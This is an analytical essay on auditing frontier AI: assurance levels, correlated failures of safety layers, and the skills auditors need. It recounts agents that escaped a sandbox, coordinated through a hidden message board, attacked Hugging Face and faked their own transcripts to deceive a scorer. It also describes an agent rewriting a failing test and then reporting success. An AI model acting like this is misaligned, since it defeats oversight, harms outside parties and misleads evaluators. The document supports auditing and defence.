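3. **The launch plan as it stood before anyone objected.** Reserved servers and a fixed date would be good evidence that OpenAI would otherwise have released the model.
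4. **Dated messages and minutes,** from the first warning to the final decision. These should show who argued for release and what part Kolter's committee played.
5. **Any commercial reasons for dropping the model,** such as high running costs or a stronger successor that was nearly ready. Zeff reports that OpenAI expected its future models to be more capable still, which may have made this one easier to give up.
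6. **Private interviews with the researchers who objected,** and with the people who wanted to launch.
7. **Records from after the decision,** including any continued use of the model by staff, and results on the same two problems for every later model built on the same base.

The embedded assessors could examine much of this if OpenAI let them review past decisions as well as current models. They would learn most by comparing this case with the file on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI released that model only weeks earlier. If researchers raised similar concerns about GPT-6 Astra and the company released it anyway, a reviewer would need to find out what changed between then and the end of the month.

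## How much confidence can the layers give together?

An auditor who saw the whole file on GPT-6.1 Astra could explain fairly confidently why OpenAI dropped it. Most auditors will see much less, so people who read their reports need to know how much a company could have hidden. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale for rating this in a single audit. How much confidence a whole stack of layers gives depends mostly on whether the layers tend to miss the same faults.

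### The four AI Assurance Levels

Each AI Assurance Level (AAL) includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Evidence the auditors gather | What they take on trust | Deception they could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Their own tests for dangerous abilities, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Nearly everything the company tells them | No deliberate concealment, only glaring gaps between policies and documents |
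| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training and test logs; records of incidents, decisions and computing use | Repeats of some of the company's tests, deeper red-teaming, interviews across departments, checks that the audited model is the one in use | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Favourable results picked from a larger set; practice that departs from policy in the areas sampled |
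| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring of models, releases and computing use; review of major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, the computing hardware, sites at short notice | Separate teams that share no dependencies, unannounced inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware, rewards for whistleblowers | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company, including fairly small hidden training runs |

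Someone who assumes that the company will cheat whenever it can would need AAL-4. The paper proposes it for uses such as checking that the United States and China are both keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. It projected that AAL-2 would become possible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors first standardised their methods and agreed how to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments started soon. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which could be defined, for example, as those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

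The paper describes AAL-1 using the accountants' term "limited assurance", although it acknowledges that some other fields would not count such work as an audit. A three-week test of one product at this level could satisfy the White House accord, but even an accurate report would reveal little about the company's other models, some of which may have fewer safeguards. The paper calls the mistake of overlooking those models "portfolio blindness".

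Money is probably not the main obstacle to better audits. The paper loosely estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company that trains frontier models. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, a think tank that promotes such audits. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* says the organisation aims to make frontier auditing possible, with some pilot projects, rather than to become a large auditor. Several of the paper's other contributors work for organisations that already test AI systems, so they have some stake in growing demand for audits.

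The paper describes three technical obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4. The hardest is completeness, because auditors can't easily tell what is missing from the material a company gives them. An engineer can disable a safety feature with a small change, or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Compute accounting is a partial answer. It compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work the company declares. If the chips ran for 100 million hours and the company can explain 97 million, the other 3 million limit the size of any hidden training run. Those hours could still be enough to retrain an existing model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

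Secrecy is another obstacle, since the information that would convince an auditor is often what a thief would most want to steal. Companies can vet auditors and divide the sensitive material among them. They may eventually use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement about a model without revealing the model, but these still need too much computing power to use at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a related system that keeps both the model and the tests private, but only on small models that were not in production.

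Finally, an auditor's conclusion can become outdated within minutes if someone changes a filter, so auditors need continuous signals from inside the company. These could come from auditors who work there permanently, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants, or from devices that let a small, agreed stream of data out of a data centre and let nothing in.

### Why four layers may be little better than two

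Adding layers seems an easier way to gain confidence than deepening any one of them. Take four layers that each miss 20% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, a fault that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other fault to get past the next. The share that all four miss is then

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

That is one fault in 625. Now assume that 10% of faults are invisible to every layer for some shared reason, while each layer still misses 20% overall. If *q* is the share of the visible faults that a layer misses, then

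0.10 + 0.90 × *q* = 0.20

so *q* is about 0.111. All four layers miss the whole invisible tenth, plus the few visible faults that happen to get past each of them:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111⁴ = 0.1001, or about 10%

This is more than 60 times the figure for independent layers, and most of the benefit of adding layers has gone by the second.

| Number of layers | Faults that all of them miss, if independent | Faults that all of them miss, with a 10% shared blind spot |
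|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |

To tell these two stacks apart, an auditor has to compare which faults the layers miss, because every layer in both stacks misses 20% when tested separately. If the auditor plants 100 faults, about four should get past two independent layers, and about 11 should get past two layers that share the blind spot. This works only if some of the planted faults fall in the blind spot, and the person planting them may have the same one.

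The difference also changes how much confidence a set of clean reports justifies. If a system has a 10% chance of a serious fault beforehand, and the layers never raise false alarms, four clean reports from independent layers reduce that chance to about 0.02%. With the blind spot, four clean reports reduce it only to 1.1%. That is still a useful improvement, but a board that multiplied the four miss rates would underestimate the remaining chance of a serious fault by a factor of about 60.

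Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades in machines with backup parts. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) points to one of their measures, the beta factor, which is the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backups. In the example, the beta factor is one half.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied the same reasoning to methods for making models safe. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, all ten would fail at once one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven real methods against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these ways of failing, though some methods differ notably from others. Their analysis is theoretical and covers how companies train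 and design models rather than how auditors check them.

They argue that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in unusual circumstances to a more reliable one that fails when the others do, and this advice applies well here. In the example with four layers, adding a fifth layer of the same kind would leave the miss rate at 10%. A much weaker fifth layer that missed half of all faults would cut it to 5%, provided it was as good at finding the faults invisible to the first four as it was at finding any others.

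### Common causes, and how to remove them

An audit firm with no financial tie to a developer may still miss the same faults as the developer's staff, because both rely on the same material.

If the internal team and the auditor both run the company's test suite, any gap in the suite is a gap in both layers. For example, a suite that tests agents one at a time can't show how a thousand of them behave together. The auditor can repeat some of the company's tests to confirm the results, but should also write its own before seeing the suite.

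If several layers rely on the same logs and someone forgets to switch on the monitor that produces them, everyone who checks those logs later will find nothing. Auditors therefore need at least one record that a different organisation keeps.

Companies usually build controls against the dangers they have listed, and an auditor who checks the controls against that same list will find that they match it. Outsiders can first draw up their own list, using incidents at other companies and private conversations with junior staff, and then compare the two.

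A board committee that reads only the auditor's summary adds little new evidence when it signs off. It could ask for a few unedited incident records each quarter, chosen at random by someone outside management.

Auditors increasingly use AI models to read transcripts, and a model may overlook or excuse behaviour it is prone to itself. It helps to have a different developer's model reread a sample, although models trained on much the same text may share some mistakes. People should read part of the sample too.

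All of this costs money and repeats work, so a company that wants efficient audits will be tempted to share tests and records between the layers.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that it never intended to release on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal server from which they could install software. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

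Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They could already get the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained an answer, so the attack could not have improved their results.

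**Controls.** The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, much of that isolation depended on one server. Agents used the server to communicate and, through previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet. Two barriers that would look separate on a diagram therefore failed through the same software.

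OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since then, and it used hindsight to improve the searches in its investigation, so the estimate may overstate what the old monitors could have done.

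OpenAI's internal staff saw parts of the problem at least three times before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier version of the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the server, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board.

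Some employees knew about the message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the incident in July did not see the significance of the agents' communication. Earlier press reports that employees did not know about the board were therefore only partly right.

If three groups each had an even chance of halting the tests and decided independently, all three would fail to halt them one time in eight. But these groups shared a weakness, because OpenAI had no clear rules for which kinds of agent behaviour had to go to senior staff or for who could stop a run, so a fourth alert might well have failed to halt the tests too.

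An internal team of the kind the accord now requires could have found the gap in monitoring without noticing any attack, just by comparing the list of running evaluations with the list the monitors covered.

An external AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol as a product would very probably have missed all this, since the research model did most of the damage and customers' versions of GPT-5.6 Sol had safeguards that the tests lacked. At AAL-2, auditors look at past incidents and interview staff in several departments, so they might have heard about the late-May sighting or the June alert, but only if they had asked about research evaluations and arrived in the right few weeks. AAL-3, with continuous monitoring of everything the company runs, is the lowest level at which detection before the attack would have been likely.

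**The board committee.** On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. Committee members could have acted on the May sighting before the attack only if someone had reported it to them, and even the leaders of incident response had not recognised that the sighting was important.

Hugging Face itself detected the attack. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company's software uses a language model to sort security signals, and linking several of those signals exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

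On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm about agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, not about the attack on Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that an OpenAI server appeared in its records. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

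Hugging Face was an independent check because it had its own logs and staff, and no reason to assume that strange activity was part of a test. But it was also the victim, so it could detect the attack only after it had begun.

Even the alarm that worked on 19 July was less independent than it looked. Within three hours of the alert, the agents had reached a store of OpenAI's passwords and keys that included credentials for the monitoring tool. If they had found those credentials a week earlier, they might have been able to interfere with the alarm as well as the barriers.

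OpenAI concluded that its controls must overlap and be independent, and it is adding separate layers of network isolation. It now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An outside auditor could test this rule by triggering realistic alerts at different hours and timing the response. To test the isolation, the auditor could ask which accounts, servers and suppliers the layers share, then work out which layers would still hold if each of these failed in turn.

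### What METR's investigators could see

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, which matches the paper's estimate of the cost of a whole AAL-1 audit. They read the agents' unedited reasoning and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. This was deeper access than an AAL-1 auditor would normally get, but for a much shorter time and a narrower purpose.

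Their investigation shows the completeness problem in practice. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, METR took random messages from the message board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It could not trace most of the messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and provided many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time they could match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set.

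The fuller set changed the findings. On their last visit, the investigators found that agents had learned to fake parts of their own records, so a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained fakes. Those that METR found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the automated scorer. METR saw no sign that agents had hidden anything larger, but could not rule it out. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* had guessed that sophisticated scheming by AI systems to undermine audits was at least a few months away. Every layer that relied on these transcripts would have used partly false evidence, even though the agents were not trying to deceive auditors.

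The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of words or word fragments, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. Using a different company's model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let its unedited transcripts leave its control.

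OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. It also admits that, while editing, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

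The most important limit for layered assurance was that METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. METR's evidence about what the agents did is strong, but the public depends largely on OpenAI's account of why the layers failed. OpenAI reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings, but a conclusion signed by CrowdStrike would be stronger evidence for outsiders. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical review on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff let the June run continue because they misjudged the danger, lacked the authority to stop it, or felt pressure to finish the tests.

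On 28 July, the day before its team first arrived at OpenAI, METR called for investigations that go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would trace the behaviour back to the training that produced it and judge whether the company's planned fixes address the cause. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after it discovered the compromised server in July, so waiting for the findings would have required a much longer pause.

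## What must an AI auditor be able to do that a financial auditor need not?

METR's investigators traced messages from the agents' board back to transcripts, using a method that every accountant learns and financial auditors apply to delivery notes and the sales ledger. But the investigators also had to make sense of the agents' reasoning and spot faked commands, which accountants do not train to do.

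### What carries over

Audits of listed companies in the US follow the rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the auditor must obtain reasonable assurance that the financial statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, and express an opinion in a report. The standard's general principles, listed in its Federal Register notice (2024), do not depend on the subject being money. They include due care, scepticism, independence, competence and professional judgement.

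*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests treating a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks, as the counterpart of a financial statement. Safety and security measures then correspond to a company's internal controls. The analogy works well for testing controls, and the auditor of the bank's loan assistant needed mostly ordinary methods.

AI auditors also need the professional scepticism expected of financial auditors. IRBA's *Professional Skepticism in the 2014 IAASB Handbook* reproduces the international definition, which combines a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of evidence. For example, if a developer reports no incidents, a sceptical auditor asks who was looking for them.

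Under PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010), a fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. An AI auditor can ask whether a fact would matter to a reasonable customer or job applicant.

PCAOB's *AS 2315* covers sampling of account balances and transactions. An AI auditor can use the same methods, but can sometimes avoid sampling because software can recalculate a whole year of decisions.

An AI auditor has to document slightly more than a financial auditor does. Financial auditors keep working papers that let an experienced outside auditor follow what they did. An AI auditor's file must also include the test code and the model's exact configuration, because nobody can repeat the work without them. The basic rule of independence is the same for both.

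Writing for ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, Danephraim Abule Endashaw of Ethiopia's Awash Bank argues that AI makes internal auditors' skills in risk, control and scepticism more relevant than ever. That is fair, but some of the questions he wants them to ask are hard to answer, such as whether the training labels are accurate and whether a model works reliably on new data.

Financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, and AI auditors inherit this weakness. Much of the public nevertheless believes that a clean financial audit rules out deliberate fraud.

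### Where the comparison breaks down

Financial auditors can add up the errors they find because all are measured in money. Many start from a threshold of about 5% of pre-tax profit, so at a company with $20 million in pre-tax profit, errors totalling less than $1 million may not matter. An AI auditor might find 40 wrong refusals, one leaked password and a chatbot that twice told a user to stop taking medicine. These have no common unit, so the auditor has to choose and defend a separate threshold for each kind of failure. Bookkeepers also enter every transaction twice, so a missing half shows up as an imbalance, but a log of conversations has no such built-in check.

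A model's outputs can vary between runs. An accountant who recalculates depreciation gets the same figure every time, so a different figure means someone made a mistake. If a model refuses an applicant in 30% of runs, two runs will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An auditor who reruns that case once and gets a different answer learns almost nothing about whether the original record was correct. The auditor has to run the case many times and decide whether the company's claim is about one decision or about how decisions are distributed across runs.

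A financial auditor examines accounts for a year that has ended, but an AI model can change while its auditor is writing the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certificates that list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that lapse when something material changes. It acknowledges that there is no consensus on how large a change must be to count. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) offers a partial solution in which auditors attach a measured risk to each criterion and check that the risk stays under control after every update, though someone must settle the criteria first.

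Accountants have a rulebook, though they argue about how to apply it. Farley and Lansang (2025) want one for AI auditors too, covering data, models and deployment, with audits that governments require and oversee. At present, an AI auditor can easily adopt a bad measure. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

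Financial auditors know that people put things in order before an audit, so they make some checks unannounced, such as counting the cash. Unannounced checks work less well on a model that can recognise a test from its content or adjust its behaviour to whoever seems to be asking.

### Reading data and rerunning evaluations

An AI auditor must be able to trace data lineage, the history of where data came from and what people did to it. To test this skill, an examiner could hand someone 50 training records from a hiring tool and ask them to follow each one back to its source. All 50 might match the personnel files, but the label "good hire" might mean "same staff number after two years". If the company issues a new number to anyone who returns from a long leave, many women who came back after having children would count as bad hires. An accountant would find every record accurate, but a competent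 AI auditor would see that the tool has learned something false. The AI auditor would also trace records from the personnel files to the training data to check whether a filter had dropped anyone.

Nobody can check the training data of a frontier model record by record when it runs to trillions of words, so the auditor samples what each filter removed and traces which earlier models the model was built from. If a developer built the model by retraining an earlier one, some of the test results in its documents may come from tests of the earlier one.

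Rerunning an evaluation takes programming skill and alertness to failures the model didn't cause. In a suitable exercise, a developer reports that its model solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks, below the company's limit of 35%. The candidate reruns the script and finds that it counted 25 tasks as failures because a server timed out. The model solved 40% of the 75 tasks that ran properly, which is over the limit.

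A good candidate wouldn't report 40% either. Long tasks are more likely to time out and may be harder, so the true figure could lie anywhere between 30% and 55%, and the candidate should run those 25 tasks again. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists similar problems that outside evaluators face, including bugs that appear only after hours of running, time-outs on very large models, and providers that switch to a weaker model without notice when their servers are overloaded.

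The candidate should also check whether the tasks were in the model's training data. Some evaluators put a canary, a distinctive string of characters, in their test files. A model that can complete the string was probably trained on those files.

### A lender that passes on accuracy

The next skill is computing error rates for subgroups, with intervals that show how uncertain they are. In an invented example, a lender's model recommends approving or refusing loans, and reviewers check 1,000 recommendations against the written lending rules. The lender requires that at least 90% of recommendations be correct and that the model refuse no more than 10% of the qualified applicants in any group.

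| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Qualified but refused | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Unqualified but approved | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Correct recommendations | 710 (94.7%) | 226 (90.4%) | 936 (93.6%) |
| False refusal rate | 4% | 18% | 6.3% |

The model passes on overall accuracy, and it would pass on group B's accuracy alone. Yet it refuses 18% of the qualified applicants in group B, four and a half times the rate in group A. Accuracy doesn't reveal this disparity because most applicants in group B are unqualified, and the model correctly refuses 144 of those 150.

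The auditor has to divide group B's 18 false refusals by its 100 qualified applicants, since only they can be falsely refused. A lender that divided by all 250 applicants in the group would report 7.2% and claim to have met the limit.

The auditor must check whether chance could explain the 18% refusal rate. The standard error is the square root of 0.18 × 0.82 / 100, or about 3.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of roughly 10.5% to 25.5%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 11.7% to 26.7%. Both intervals lie above the limit, so the model fails. If the sample had only 20 qualified applicants from group B, with 4 refused, the Wilson interval would run from 8% to 42%. The auditor could then neither pass nor fail the model and would have to ask for more files.

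An auditor who examines many groups must also expect some to look bad by chance. If each of 20 groups has an independent 5% chance of failing through luck alone, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail.

If the lender repaired the model so that both groups had the same error rates, with 4% of qualified applicants refused and 8% of unqualified ones approved, it would approve 67% of group A and 43% of group B. Group B's approval rate would be 65% of group A's, which would fail the four-fifths rule if the lender borrowed that rule from hiring. Among approved applicants, 4% in group A and 11% in group B would be unqualified. Even a model that made no mistakes would approve only 40% of group B, because only 40% of the group is qualified.

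As long as a larger share of group A qualifies, no model can equalise all these measures at once. The UK roadmap describes how the British Standards Institution (BSI) uses the standard ISO/IEC 24027 to measure bias consistently. Consistent measurement lets customers compare two lenders, but someone still has to decide which measure should take priority. That decision depends on what the law requires and on whether the lending rules that define "qualified" are fair to group B, and a statistician can't settle either question alone.

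### Attacks, agents' logs and model weights

In adversarial testing, the auditor tries to make a system fail. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for what evaluation reports should disclose, notes that this work takes specialised adversarial thinking and security expertise. Skill at it varies greatly. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 students from one university course attacked a generative AI system, with and without help from AI agents. Their success varied so much that the researchers compared each student's two success rates instead of pooling all the attempts. Experienced professionals may vary less, but a finding that no attack succeeded still depends on the attackers' skill.

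An examiner could check a tester's skill by providing a model with ten planted weaknesses and allowing two days to find them. A tester who finds only two is not qualified to vouch for another model. Even when an excellent tester finds no weaknesses, some may remain. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this to penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to break into their networks. A hostile government with more time and money might succeed where the experts failed.

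An AI auditor must be able to work out what an agent did from its log. To test this, an examiner could give a candidate the log of an agent that was told to fix a program that was failing a test. After 400 actions, the agent reports that all the tests pass, but at action 212 it rewrote the failing test. The candidate has to find that action, decide whether the instructions allowed it, and judge whether the final report was misleading. A harder version includes an instruction at action 90 that came from a web page instead of the user, so the candidate has to separate what people asked for from what the agent merely read. The hardest version contains a faked command, like those in METR's investigation, which the candidate can catch only by comparing the log with the server's own records.

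Checking the security of model weights is largely conventional security work applied to a very valuable file. The auditor lists every copy, including backups and compressed versions, and everyone who can read one. The auditor then calculates how long a thief would need to copy the weights out. At 100 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte file takes under three hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 gigabytes a day, it takes 100 days, which gives the security team time to notice, but a version compressed to a quarter of the size takes only 25 days. With the company's permission, a competent auditor would also place a dummy file of the right size on the servers, try to move it out, and see whether anyone reacts.

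Penetration testers already do much of this for other industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the lead auditor see their findings even when the company hires them separately, because conventional testers may not cover dangers specific to AI. One of these is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training data that makes the model misbehave.

### Interpretability results and safety cases

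A developer may support a claim with a reading of the model's internal activity. For example, its researchers might train a probe on true and false statements and report that the probe detects lying with 95% accuracy. An auditor needs to know how such a probe could mislead, but doesn't need to be able to invent one.

A good exercise gives the candidate a lie-detection probe that looks accurate but has learned the wrong thing. Suppose most of the false statements in its training data were about money. A candidate who tries it on true statements about money and on lies about the weather will find that it detects the topic rather than lying. A stronger candidate will also ask what happens when researchers suppress the activity that the probe reads. If the model lies just as often, the activity may accompany lying without causing it. This skill is worth testing because some investigators in the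 AuditBench experiments had good evidence from their tools and still drew the wrong conclusion.

Judging a safety case requires all the other skills, and it is the hardest to examine because there may be no single right answer. An examiner can remove a necessary premise from a sound case and see which auditors fail to notice the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which an examiner could do by giving the same case to ten auditors separately. If five would accept the case and five would reject it, the verdict depends on whom the company hires. The examiner learns less about the auditors' quality if they agree, because ten people with the same training can make the same mistake.

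### Foundational, specialist and sector skills

Hardly anyone could pass all these exercises. *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), reports on a panel that tried to categorize the skills. Cari Miller, who heads AI governance at the Center for Inclusive Change in the United States, began with three areas of assessment. Oversight covers a company's policies and how it applies them, performance covers accuracy and robustness statistics, and design covers how data flow through a system and where the gaps are.

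Miller then separated foundational from specialist skills. Foundational skills let someone plan a targeted evaluation and recognise a conflict of interest, whatever the system. Specialist skills involve a deeper technical understanding of particular kinds of AI. Auditing the lender in the example takes both. Anyone with foundational training should ask for error rates by group, but choosing the right interval for a small sample takes a specialist.

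Miller considered the use of the system the most important layer, because evaluating a self-driving car differs greatly from evaluating a hiring system or a tool that detects cancer. The sector knowledge that requires is easy to underrate. A data scientist with no recruitment experience could calculate every rate correctly but never learn that the company reissues staff numbers after a long leave. An ICAEW roundtable had already debated in 2023 whether the UK should accredit AI professionals in general or by sector.

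Two other panellists proposed minimum requirements for everyone. Dan Howl of BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, wanted a basic grasp of statistics and Bayesian probability, a method of updating beliefs as evidence arrives. Gareth James, a partner at the accounting firm EY, thought that people who assure AI systems should have used them and helped to build them. EY gives its staff that experience by trying AI on its internal systems first. The firm benefits if customers value this experience, but people who have built a system do know where builders take shortcuts.

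### One auditor or a mixed team

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes the skills people expect of AI auditors, from statistics, data science and software engineering to business processes, corporate governance and law. One person with a working knowledge of all these would cost less than a team and might notice faults that fall between two specialisms, such as the mislabelled hires, which involve both personnel records and training data. But someone with that breadth probably could not break a frontier model's safeguards or judge a probe.

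Financial auditing does not expect one person to have all the necessary expertise. When the PCAOB was drafting its new general standard, the Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for US audit firms, objected that the wording might not let a team meet the competence requirement through its members' combined knowledge (CAQ, 2023). It also worried that auditors might have to be experts in matters beyond accounting and auditing. An AI audit is largely about such matters, so the case for a team is stronger.

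Maurice Chiodo takes the most demanding position. He told Krywko that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because a role with no counterpart among the auditors "can't be audited". There is some support for this view in aviation. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that by the time of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US regulator had delegated so much that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. One lesson the paper draws is that overseers without their own technical expertise risk becoming rubber stamps.

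Taken literally, though, the rule would be very expensive at a company with hundreds of specialised jobs, and one experienced engineer can probably examine several of them. Mirroring also leaves gaps. If the developers of a hiring tool never employed a psychologist, an audit team that mirrors theirs won't have one either, and nobody will ask whether the tool's scores predict good work. The rule works better as a minimum. For each role, the lead auditor should be able to name someone on the team who could tell whether that work was done badly.

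The two teams below are illustrative. One has five people, who spend a total of 41 working days auditing a small vendor's hiring tool, which scores applicants with a fairly simple model. The other has 17 people, who spend several months on a frontier audit.

| Work | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the audit and signing the report | An auditor with assurance training, 12 days | A lead auditor and a deputy |
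| Data lineage and statistics | A data scientist, 15 days | A statistician and a data engineer |
| Running evaluations and attacks | The same data scientist | Three evaluation engineers and two red-teamers |
| Knowledge of the field | An occupational psychologist, 6 days | A virologist and a specialist in cyberattacks |
| Software and security | A software engineer, 5 days | Two penetration testers |
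| The model's training and internal workings | The same data scientist | An engineer who has trained large models and an interpretability researcher |
| Law, governance and interviews | An employment lawyer, 3 days | A lawyer and a governance auditor |

The specialists need to work together, not just send the lead auditor separate chapters. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems with several connected parts, cites a radiology audit in which a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reading every case the AI got wrong. Without the radiologist, the data scientist might not see which errors would hurt a patient, and the radiologist might need the data scientist's help to see what the errors had in common. Experts in the field took part in 44.8% of the documents reviewed. Most documents used the word "auditor" without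 stating the person's position, qualifications or skills. When an audit involved several parties, it was often unclear who was responsible for the outcome.

The main drawback of a team is that each member can assume someone else has done a test. If the virologist assumes that the red-teamers tested the biology filter, and they assume that the virologist did, nobody tests it. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes making one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work. It also suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

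The frontier team also needs time to learn how the company works. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checks on whether people still understand the research that AI does for them. It calls for auditors who match subject experts in technical qualifications and who learn the company's architecture, methods and standards before they start, so outsiders would need a long engagement. The paper also recommends rotating auditors so that new people periodically examine each team's work, but every rotation loses some of that knowledge of the company.

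Seventeen such people will be hard to find. "The AI universe is a very small one," says Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). The UK government reports that assurance firms there also struggle to hire people with the full range of skills, and that nobody yet knows exactly what the right combination is. A consortium led by BCS has the task of defining that combination in its first year.

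Many audits will therefore go ahead without all the expertise they need. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) asks auditors to state how any missing expertise limits their conclusions. For example, if the hiring tool's auditors could not find a psychologist, they might still report reliable error rates for every group, but they should warn the employer that nobody checked whether a high score predicts good work.

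## How are AI auditors trained and certified?

No single qualification covers everything the hiring tool's five auditors had to do, let alone the work of the frontier team's seventeen. People come into AI auditing from IT audit, accountancy, certification firms and AI research, and each group has had to prove something different to enter the field. Auditors with certificates have mostly passed exams about AI, while those from research have mostly shown that they can test a model and may never have learned how to plan an audit or word a conclusion.

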